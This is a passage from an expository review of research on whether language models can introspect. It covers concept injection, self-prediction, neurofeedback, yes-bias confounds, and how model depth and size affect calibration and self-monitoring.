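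None of this establishes a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues argue that good task performance alone never can, and that an experiment has to find a case where first-order and second-order explanations predict different results. Suppose a model declines to name the capital of Australia because its scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" are close, at 2.0 and 1.8. Like the unit that subtracted one score from another, it may be responding to a fact about the options rather than representing its own answer as unreliable. It would do equally well on a confidence test in either case.

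Researchers could try to distinguish the explanations by disturbing the model's retrieval of the fact so that "Sydney" scored 5.0 and "Canberra" 1.0. A rule based on the gap between the scores would then make the model answer "Sydney" with high confidence. A model that monitored the retrieval itself might detect the disturbance and pass the question on, although an alarm that reacts to any unusual activity could produce the same decision.

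## Whether language models can report their internal states

A model can do well on a confidence test by responding to facts about the question. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that find or create a fact about the model's internal state that the text does not reveal, then check whether the model can report it. Such tests are hard to run on people. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars still consider human introspection an elaborate illusion after more than a century of research. With a neural network, researchers can at least read and change the internal state.

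### Models that predict their own answers

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues asked language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its answer to a prompt without first writing the answer. The researchers trained two models on facts about the first model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Because both had learned from the same facts, Binder and colleagues concluded that the first model had privileged access to information about itself.

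The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, but did not retrain it on the hypothetical questions. Its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing the old behaviour. The ability was narrow, though. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' summary, reports that models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories. The training also did not improve related skills, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

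A model could correctly report a property of the answer it would give without representing itself. A person asked for the second letter of the city she would name as Australia's capital can think "Canberra" and read off the "a". As Singh and colleagues point out, a model can likewise work out its answer internally and then read a property from it. This is privileged access, because an outsider does not have that answer, but the answer is a first-order result about Australia rather than about the model.

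Other researchers dispute that models have even this privileged access. Models with different training differ in many ways, and a model resembles itself more than it resembles another model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song and colleagues therefore compared models with nearly identical knowledge and gave them no extra training. They tested knowledge of language because the probability a model assigns to a sentence directly measures what it has learned about such sentences. They asked models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with these probabilities. According to van Duijn and colleagues, a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

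Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process available to an outsider that requires no more computation. A model that infers its temperature setting from the style of its own sentence fails this standard.

Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. The study trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose things like flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person gave randomly assigned weights to five attributes, such as price. The models learned from example choices without being shown the weights. When asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models gave reports that correlated with the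 weights actually driving their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions without the training had to guess, and their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Practice at accurate reporting raised the trained models' correlations to about 0.75, even for kinds of choices that the practice had not covered.

The models could not have worked out these weights from common sense or from choices visible in the conversation. But training may have stored a fact such as "this buyer cares most about price", which they later recalled. A person can know that she prefers window seats without observing herself choose one. Because of this possibility, which Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, their result is better evidence of self-knowledge than of monitoring.

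### Concept injection

In 2025, Lindsey tested whether a language model can detect a state that exists only while it is running. He put a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected one.

To get a vector for "bread", he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it answers. He then subtracts the average activations for many other words. In the test itself, a prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on some trials. From just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the answer, he adds the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

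h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the original state, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. In response to a prompt, the tested model reports whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A second model grades the answer, which succeeds only if it is affirmative, names the concept and is coherent. The answer must also report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise the tested model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

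Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported one. Some variants trained not to refuse requests often raised false alarms, as did base models, which did no better than chance overall.

The result depends heavily on where the concept is injected and how strongly. Opus 4.1 did best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through its layers and the strength (α) was 2 or 4. The model usually missed weaker injections, while stronger ones dominated its answer. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When "amphitheaters" was injected near the last layer, the model denied any injection, used the word in its next sentence and only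 then remarked that this was odd. In that case it noticed the word by reading its own text, which an outside reader could also do.

The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without giving it the explanation, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly. Claude may have been embellishing when it described an injected vector for capital letters as "overly intense".

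Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident. He then repeated the test and injected "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence. The model now accepted the word as intended much more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have this effect.

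The model therefore seems to check an answer against activations from before the answer, and to disown it when they don't match. This monitoring affects what the model says next, and the researchers did not train the model for the test. A first-order explanation is still possible, because the injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" became a sensible reply. The model was still able to copy the sentence accurately, but it may have read the words correctly and drawn the wrong associations from them. This experiment also worked best at a different layer, just over halfway up, which suggests to Lindsey that models have several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability.

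### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, people watch their own brain activity in real time and learn to change it. Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in 2025. They picked a direction in the model's activation space, scored sentences by the model's activations along it, and turned each score into one of two labels. To test monitoring, they showed the model labeled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one. To test control, they had it shift its own activations toward a given label. Models could do both tasks to some extent.

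The sentences came from a collection about everyday ethics. One was "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and another replaced "loved" with "hated". If the label follows a direction that separates acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, the model can learn that label 1 goes with bad behaviour and label the next sentence accordingly, without any information about its own activations.

Singh and colleagues tested whether this explained the results by shuffling the labels before fitting the direction, so that it no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level expected from always guessing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For these, a simple classifier given only the input representations, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as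 the models.

A similar problem affects a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to report how strongly they held conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris but be given a prompt stating that it is Rome. The researchers measured each belief's strength inside the model and sorted the values into three groups, and the model had to name the right group. Gemma 3 27B was right on 48% of trials for the true belief and 42% for the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifier reached 57% and 50% from the input representations of "France" and "Rome" alone. The classifier may have used something as simple as how common the names are.

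These checks remove the evidence for privileged access in both studies, though they don't prove that the models lack it. A direction fitted to shuffled labels is arbitrary, and a model might read its activations along some directions but not along that one. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, note that Ji-An's models did better on directions that were easy to interpret and that explained more of the variation. The models may have a narrow form of self-access, or such directions may just be easier to guess from the text.

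The control task has a related weakness. A model that can infer what a label means can shift its activations by preparing to write something with that meaning. Lindsey notes that this could happen even if the researchers replace the model's output with fixed text, because the model may still prepare words that it never writes.

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states while the written text stays the same. He told a model to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but still represented it somewhat when told not to. In Opus 4.1, this representation faded before the last layer and so left almost no trace in the output. Prompts that only mentioned thinking about aquariums had much less effect than an instruction to do so. Models can therefore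 change their activations on request without changing their text. But the experiment doesn't show that they check whether they have succeeded, and Lindsey grants that this kind of control may not require introspection.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must require both privileged access, so that cues in the input are not enough to pass it, and second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a second-order representation. A test can meet the first condition and still fail the second.

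Concept injection meets the first condition because the text is the same with and without the injection. The second condition is harder to meet. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so his results cannot distinguish between them.

Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They tested open models because outsiders cannot inject concepts into Claude. When the only possible answers were injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B seemed to replicate Lindsey's result, with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also often reported an injection on gaslight trials.

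The researchers then added a third answer, that the prompt had manipulated the model. Llama scored close to chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen3 could not separate the two kinds of interference either, and mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result when offered two answers but also failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported an injection.

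This is good evidence that these models do not specifically detect injections, but weaker evidence that they don't monitor themselves. An obsessive prompt may well put a model into an unusual state, so a model that reports a disturbance could be right about its state and wrong about the cause, just as a dizzy person can know that something is off without knowing why. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might not identify where a disturbance came from, and that a network could tell the two sources apart without any second-order representation.

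The sceptical view therefore rests mainly on the second condition. The tampering alarm that Singh and colleagues imagine, which reacts only to the size of a signal, would explain Lindsey's detections equally well. They say researchers should call such an alarm a representation of the model's processing only if that description explains something more. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would help: the signal responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, other parts of the network use it to hedge or change course, and it follows the abnormality itself rather than a physical side effect. To check the third, if an intervention usually makes activations larger, researchers could test interventions that don't, and large activations that have another cause.

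This standard is demanding, and definitions of metacognition that accept feelings without judgments do not require it. Under those definitions, an alarm could be a simple form of monitoring if the model used it to control its behaviour. In the injection experiments, however, the model usually only answers a question about the alarm.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as successful only if the model also named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities. They ran the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 32%, averaged over several strengths. Neither gave a false alarm in trials without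 an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of answers at any layer.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, though they should have been related to it if the models had partly recognised it. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when it is just asked to name a word, so it seems to have detected an anomaly and then given its default answer. Both models' other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things.

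Three further experiments supported this explanation. In the first, the researchers made the model say the concept word before the trial began. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24% at one layer, but detection rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. In the second, they stopped the injection just before the model started to answer. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while right ones took longer, averaging up to about 43 words at one layer. By then the injection had been pushing the model toward the concept for some time, so saying the word did not show that the model had recognised it.

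Lederman and Mahowald do not regard this as a failure of introspection. They compare it with the 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. On this reading, the model detects that something is wrong, then makes up what it is. The evidence fits both this reading and the simple alarm that Singh and colleagues describe. An alarm that signals only that something is unusual would be of limited use for metacognition, because the system could not tell which step to repeat.

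The same doubt may apply to Claude. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which Opus 4.1 detected in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were strong. The words it then reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern, and he suspects it made them up. In his main experiment he kept injecting the concept while Claude answered, so the injection itself may have caused Claude to name some concepts correctly. That would not explain how Claude reported an injection before naming anything.

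### A general push toward "yes"

Hahami and colleagues traced the apparent detections of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to a simpler effect, a shift toward answering YES. They injected concepts while the model read a sentence, then asked it whether it had detected a thought there, with YES or NO as the possible answers. Without an injection, NO scored 3.96 points higher than YES. The strongest injection at the lowest layer moved the scores 3.19 points toward YES. After the researchers corrected for the model's usual preference for NO, this shift looked like 97% detection accuracy.

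They then repeated the injections but asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The same injection moved the scores for these questions 3.22 points toward YES. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of questions were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The injection made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. On average, the model still did not claim a detection, because a shift of 3.19 points toward YES left NO ahead by 0.77.

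Larger models do not show the same pattern. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no, injection did not make it say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald found that injection lowered the odds of "yes" on such questions in their models. On the detection question, injection raised the odds of "yes" in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even when the model went on to answer no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a test by Godet in which a model detected injections better than chance without having to answer yes or no.

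Models can still be biased toward yes when the question is more unusual. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether it detected an injection into a different model. At many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself, so they counted only the other layers as good evidence. Even at those layers, under one strong injection, it said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than any of these, so the bias doesn't explain all of its detections, but simply counting yes answers would overstate them.

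Hahami and colleagues also designed a task that a model cannot pass just by tending to answer yes. They injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injection. Then they swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. With strengths of 3 and 7 at an early layer, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Strengths of 3 and 5 were harder to tell apart. When they injected the concept at layer 15 or later of the model's 32 layers, it did no better than chance. The model could also often tell which of ten sentences had received an injection.

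This shows that even a small model can use information about a disturbance inside itself to answer a question. But that information may be very easy to get. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe could often locate the altered sentence even in untrained networks. The effects of a strong injection spread to later tokens, and a model that learned to pick out the most unusual sentence would not need a broader view of its own processing.

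### Recovering the injected concept

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. They also wrote the model's first reply in advance, so it could not infer the concept from its own words. Any detection therefore had to come from the intermediate results that a transformer stores for each token as it reads, which the attention mechanism can use later.

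The model at first seemed unable to do this, as an injection raised its probability of answering yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's study. With this document, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length helped little. The logit lens showed that the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, and the last layers then reduced it. A model can therefore deny an injection even when it has information about it.

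Injecting the concept vector shifted answers to unrelated questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. It shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts by more than it shifted answers to the question about injection. Random noise of the same size as the concept vector had almost no effect, so the model did not respond to just any disturbance.

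The researchers also tested whether the model retained information about which concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked it to pick the injected one. With the best prompt, and reading the answer from a layer near the top, they recovered "programming" almost every time, "death" in 89% of cases and "truth" in 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information. Overall, the model's answers provided 1.66 bits, slightly more than it takes to narrow nine options down to three.

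An alarm that carried no information about the concept could not produce this result. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. A lingering trace of "death" could make the model more likely to choose the number next to "death", much as an injected "love" signal makes "love" the likely next word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about second-order monitoring. They also report that the concept was easiest to recover under a prompt where the model could not detect the injection at all, so in this model too, one ability can be present without the other.

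Prompts affect these results so strongly that a failure on one prompt proves little. The best score was 84%, which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient. This score averages its accuracy on trials with and without an injection, and chance is 50%. But a model could answer that question from the effects of the concept itself. Adding a document to the prompt helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Qwen2.5 72B, which had almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, reached 79% or more whenever the prompt included a document.

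### Which claims hold for which models

The best-supported claim is that an injected concept can change what some models report about themselves without first appearing in their text. This holds for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and for several large open models. *Introspection or entropy*, a critical post that includes a replication on open models, accepts that such experiments support Lindsey's first two requirements, that a report is accurate and that it depends on the state it describes. None of these models has a component built to monitor the rest, so an ordinary transformer can detect at least some disturbances in its own processing without one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the apparent ability to tell whether a concept was injected does not hold up when tested with control questions, but the ability to judge the relative strength of injections does.

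Evidence on Llama 3.1 405B conflicts. Lederman and Mahowald found detections at every layer they tested, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result under stricter criteria. Its author suspects that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. The two Llama results may differ because Lederman and Mahowald tried a wide range of strengths and kept those at which detection peaked at 25% or more.

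The claim that models specifically recognise interference with their activations fails for the open models Singh and colleagues tested. Their three-way test has not yet settled the question for Claude. Knowledge of the concept is doubtful in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and only partly supported in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. No experiment has established that any model has a second-order representation, and Lindsey says this of his own results.

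*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller examined how far models' view of themselves as AI leads them to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. He calls the overall picture fairly messy. He thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it, though he does not consider the question settled.

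Shiller's conclusion depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. He assumes that current training should not be expected to produce introspection, so a simpler explanation of the same behaviour should be preferred. Someone who expects large networks to develop self-monitoring might require less evidence. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' models, whose activations outsiders cannot alter. Shiller argues that researchers at those companies must now show that their models are different, since other factors can explain similar behaviour in open models.

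## Whether deeper, wider or larger networks monitor themselves better

If self-monitoring develops as networks grow, large models should be better at it than small ones. Lindsey's comparison of Claude models is consistent with this, since the most capable ones did best on most of his tests. But Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, and a large model usually differs from a small one in much more than its number of layers. To test whether depth is enough, researchers have to separate its effects from those of everything else that tends to grow with it.

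### Depth is not size

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a standard transformer, the attention part of each layer has four tables of connection strengths, each with width × width entries. The rest of the layer has two tables that are each four times as large. Together they have 12 × width² entries, so

parameters in all layers ≈ 12 × layers × width²

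A network with 32 layers of width 4,096 has 12 × 32 × 4,096² parameters in its layers, or about 6.4 billion. A network with 64 layers of width 2,896 has about the same number, but its signal passes through twice as many steps. Doubling the width of the 32-layer network would give it about 26 billion parameters without adding any steps.

Changing a network's depth also changes its width or its number of parameters. Doubling the layers at a width of 4,096 gives 12.9 billion parameters, so any improvement might come from the extra parameters. Adding layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed makes each layer narrower, which could hurt a monitor even if the added steps helped it. A careful experiment would compare networks of different depths both at the same width and at the same number of parameters.

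The model families that companies release don't isolate the effects of depth, width or size. In Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, while the 7-billion-parameter model has 28 much wider ones. Training often changes with size as well. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) lists reasoning models that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5. Those with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters started from models specialised in mathematics, while those with 14 and 32 billion started from general models.

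### Calibration in image classifiers

Researchers first varied depth and width separately in image classifiers to measure their effects on calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained residual networks, whose layers add to a running signal as a transformer's do, to sort small photographs into 100 categories. They varied the number of layers in one series, keeping 64 filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer. In another, they varied the number of filters and kept 14 layers. Expected calibration error rose substantially with both depth and width, even though deeper and wider networks can classify more accurately.

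Guo and colleagues attribute this to the way training rewards confidence. Suppose a network has two categories to choose from and scores the right one 2 points above the other. It gives the right answer a probability of 88%, and its training penalty is about 0.13. If training widens the gap to 4 points, the probability rises to 98% and the penalty falls to about 0.02. A large network can classify nearly all its training images correctly, and further training can then keep lowering the penalty by widening the gaps. The network still makes mistakes on new images, but it is now very confident in them.

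Depth was not the only influence on calibration. A 110-layer network became worse calibrated when the researchers weakened weight decay, a training setting that keeps connection strengths small. Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality for any of these factors. They also found that dividing all of a network's scores by the same number corrected its confidence surprisingly well on most datasets. For example, if the scores for two possible answers differ by 4, dividing both by 2 lowers the network's confidence from 98% to 88%. Because this correction treats every image alike, it can't show which answers are doubtful, so much of the problem was the general level of confidence. The deeper networks may have separated their right and wrong answers as well as the shallow ones did.

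Later work found that larger networks are not always worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images. On images that differed from the training data, such as blurred photographs or drawings, the larger models were better calibrated.

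The differences between families mattered more. At a given accuracy, Vision Transformers, which process images much as language models process text, were better calibrated than a family of residual networks called BiT. Neither changing a BiT model's size nor training it on more data closed the gap. When Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT model trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, the calibration error after correction stayed between 0.018 and 0.019. A larger BiT model had errors between 0.024 and 0.031, but it had about twice as many layers and was three times as wide, so this comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width. Architecture strongly affected calibration, although no network in these families has a part that monitors the rest.

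*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) suggests that the earlier trend may partly reflect survivorship bias, because researchers had mostly ignored architectures that performed badly. In its comparisons, networks with fewer parameters were not necessarily better calibrated, and width had only a modest effect on one standard image dataset.

*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports how the prediction error of residual networks changed as both depth and width varied, but it does not measure self-monitoring. In narrow networks, adding layers could stop reducing the error and even raise it, while in wide ones the error fell more steadily with depth. If self-monitoring behaves similarly, the effect of depth will depend on the width at which researchers test it.

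### Confidence in larger language models

Language models with more parameters generally do better on tests of metacognition, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. They caution that the pattern rests on few data points. The models were either small, with fewer than 9 billion parameters, or commercial ones of undisclosed size, and the studies used different tasks. Larger models also tend to be more accurate, which can itself raise their AUROC.

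Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, don't fit the pattern well. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some series the smallest model did this best.

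Sha and colleagues blame the written reasoning. Long, deterministic chains of steps improved the answers but made it harder for a model to evaluate them. This may be because every step leads to the model's answer, so the model finds little reason to doubt it even when a step is wrong. When the researchers trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models also became worse at evaluating themselves, so size can't be the direct cause. However, Liu and colleagues note that all the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the trade-off may not hold for other kinds of tasks.

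Size may matter more for control than for monitoring. Liu and colleagues describe a study of prompting reasoning models to reflect on their work. Below about 7 to 9 billion parameters, this prompting could do harm. The small models found and fixed some errors but introduced new ones. This could be a failure of ordinary skill, just as a beginner at chess may sense that a move is bad and replace it with a worse one.

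*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* questions whether weaker models must have less reliable confidence. The study reduced performance in several ways, including using smaller models, degrading their memory and cutting their reasoning short. The quality of the models' confidence depended strongly on where their competence came from, not just on performance. Two models with the same test score could therefore differ in how well they monitor themselves.

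### Six sizes of Qwen

Independent researchers also repeated concept injection on six Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, running 24,600 trials. They injected one of four concepts (silence, fear, celebration or ocean) and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual about its processing. Another model judged whether the injected model had detected and identified the concept. The researchers then subtracted the failure rate on trials without an injection from the success rate on trials with one.

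| Parameters | Layers | Width | Difference, in points | Difference leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 896 | −34.8 | – |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 1,536 | −12.8 | +13.2 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 2,048 | +28.4 | – |
| 7 billion | 28 | 3,584 | +31.3 | – |
| 14 billion | 48 | 5,120 | +41.1 | – |
| 32 billion | 64 | 5,120 | −48.8 | +20.0 |

Up to 14 billion parameters, the score rises with each increase in size but not with each increase in depth. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 3-billion one despite having eight fewer layers. The deepest model scored worst. It refused to go along with the question in 44% of trials, typically by writing that an AI has no thoughts or feelings, and the researchers counted refusals as failures.

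With refusals excluded, the 32-billion-parameter model almost never gave a false alarm, but it still scored below the 3-billion one. A version of the 32-billion model trained further on computer code never refused and scored +58.5. The two versions have the same depth and width, yet their scores differ by 38.5 points even without the refusals, while the 3-billion and 14-billion models differ by only 12.7.

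This experiment is less precise than its number of trials suggests, because it used only four concepts and their scores differed greatly. Averaged over the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the score was 66.2 for silence and 16.8 for ocean. The high score for silence is also hard to interpret, since the injection can push a model to write about quiet and stillness. A larger model may simply work the concept into a more coherent answer, which the judge would accept.

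### Finding the altered sentence

Some tests avoid refusals and don't require anyone to judge free text. In one that Victor Godet published in 2025, the model reads five numbered sentences while the researcher injects a concept into one of them. The researcher writes the start of the answer in advance, so the model only has to supply that sentence's number, and guessing is right 20% of the time. Godet repeated each trial with the injection in every position so that favoring a particular number would not improve the score.

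He tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 500 predictions for each. Performance rose above chance at around 1 billion parameters and improved steadily with size. Gemma 3 27B was right 98% of the time when he injected the concept at layer 18 of 62, though he ran only 50 predictions at each layer.

To answer correctly, a model needs some information about the injection, because the text is the same in every position. But it may not need to treat that information as being about itself. In a follow-up experiment, Qwen2.5 14B found the injected sentence 89% of the time. It also chose that sentence 90% of the time when asked which was the most abstract, but only 1% of the time when asked which was the most concrete. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they probably made a sentence seem more abstract, and the model could have found the injected sentence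 by picking the one whose meaning stood out.

Other controls support this explanation. With no injection, Qwen2.5 14B picked a sentence full of typing errors as the one with the injected thought in 100% of cases, a sentence in capitals in 92% and a sentence in French in 87%. When one sentence had an injection and another had typing errors, it picked the one with errors 94% of the time and the one with the injection 6%. A warning that one sentence might be an unusual-looking decoy made almost no difference.

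The rise with size could therefore come from better comparison of sentences. That ability does depend on the model's internal state, but a larger model would also be better at finding the odd one out in a list when its activations had not been altered.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, used the same test and the task in which a model judges which of two injections is stronger. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. They injected 1,000 concept vectors into each model at every third layer and at six strengths, with 20 trials per vector and position. Llama 1B did no better than chance at finding the sentence, while the 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B model about 88%. On the strength task with abstract concepts, the Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, from smallest to largest.

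These scores are from each model's best combination of layer and strength. A deeper model has more layers to test, and so more chances of a high score. Llama 1B has 16 layers and 36 combinations, while the 8B model has 32 layers and 66 combinations. The largest Gemma model activates only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so it can store more than the 4B model but doesn't do much more computation per token.

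### Training a small model to find it

Hahami and colleagues then trained the Llama models on the sentence task, using ten sentences instead of five, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. For each example, they ran the model on a list of sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and adjusted the model to give that sentence's number. Each of the three rounds of training used 1,000 examples. They kept the original connection strengths fixed and trained small adjustments alongside them, without adding layers.

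Averaged over layers and strengths, accuracy rose with training from 9.6% to 60.6% for the 1B model, from 14.4% to 34.7% for the 3B model and from 16.8% to 28.3% for the 8B model. At its best combination of layer and strength, the trained 1B model was right every time. The 1B model's sixteen layers were therefore enough for this task, so the untrained model did not fail for lack of depth.

The smallest model also ended up well ahead of the larger ones. The training design is probably part of the reason. The researchers injected concepts only at layers 0 to 15, which covers all of the 1B model but little more than half of the 3B model and half of the 8B model, then tested all three models over their whole depth. But even if the larger models scored only at chance for injections at the layers left out of training, their average at the trained layers would be about 51% for the 3B model and 44%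 for the 8B model, still below the 1B model's 60.6%. The injections may also have been relatively weaker in the larger models, since the same strength disturbs a large activation less than a small one.

Hahami and colleagues argue that the training taught a general ability, because the 1B model also improved on the strength task, which it had not practised. With the training method that worked best for this task, its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so on average the model went from usually naming the weaker injection to performing at about chance. The evidence for a general ability is stronger at the best combination of layer and strength, where accuracy rose from about 50% to 100%.

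Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. Before training, the 3B model peaked at about 65% when choosing among five sentences but at 100% when choosing among ten, which should be harder. The paper also interprets its control for yes-answers in two opposite ways. The main text repeats the researchers' earlier conclusion that injections push Llama 3.1 8B toward "yes" on any question, which is the only interpretation that makes sense, but an appendix cites the same correlation as proof of real detection.

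### A null result at three sizes

The push toward "yes" also affected an experiment on models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Independent researchers injected 50 concepts and measured how far each injection moved the model toward answering yes to "Did you detect an injected thought?" They then subtracted how far it moved the answers to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. A positive difference would mean that the injection affected the answer about the model more than the factual answers.

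The average score was negative at every size, at −0.52 for the 8B model, −0.35 for the 14B model and −2.83 for the 32B model. The 8B model had positive scores for 18 of the 50 concepts, the 14B model for 19 and the 32B model for none. The shift on factual questions accounted for 80% of the variation in the shift on the detection question in the 8B model and 88% in the 14B model.

In the 32B model, by contrast, injection shifted the answer about injected thoughts by only 0.72 points but shifted factual answers by 3.55 points. This negative score shows that the injections disturbed factual answers, but it doesn't rule out detection. Without injection, the 32B model was also much less certain of "no" on the detection question than on the factual ones, so equal shifts may not mean the same thing for both. Still, these results show no sign that detection increases with model size.

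These results may conflict partly because of the prompts, since a larger model may fail only because a prompt doesn't suit it, as in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. But the clearest improvement with size is on the sentence task, which a model can pass just by spotting an oddity.

### Whether models use their added layers

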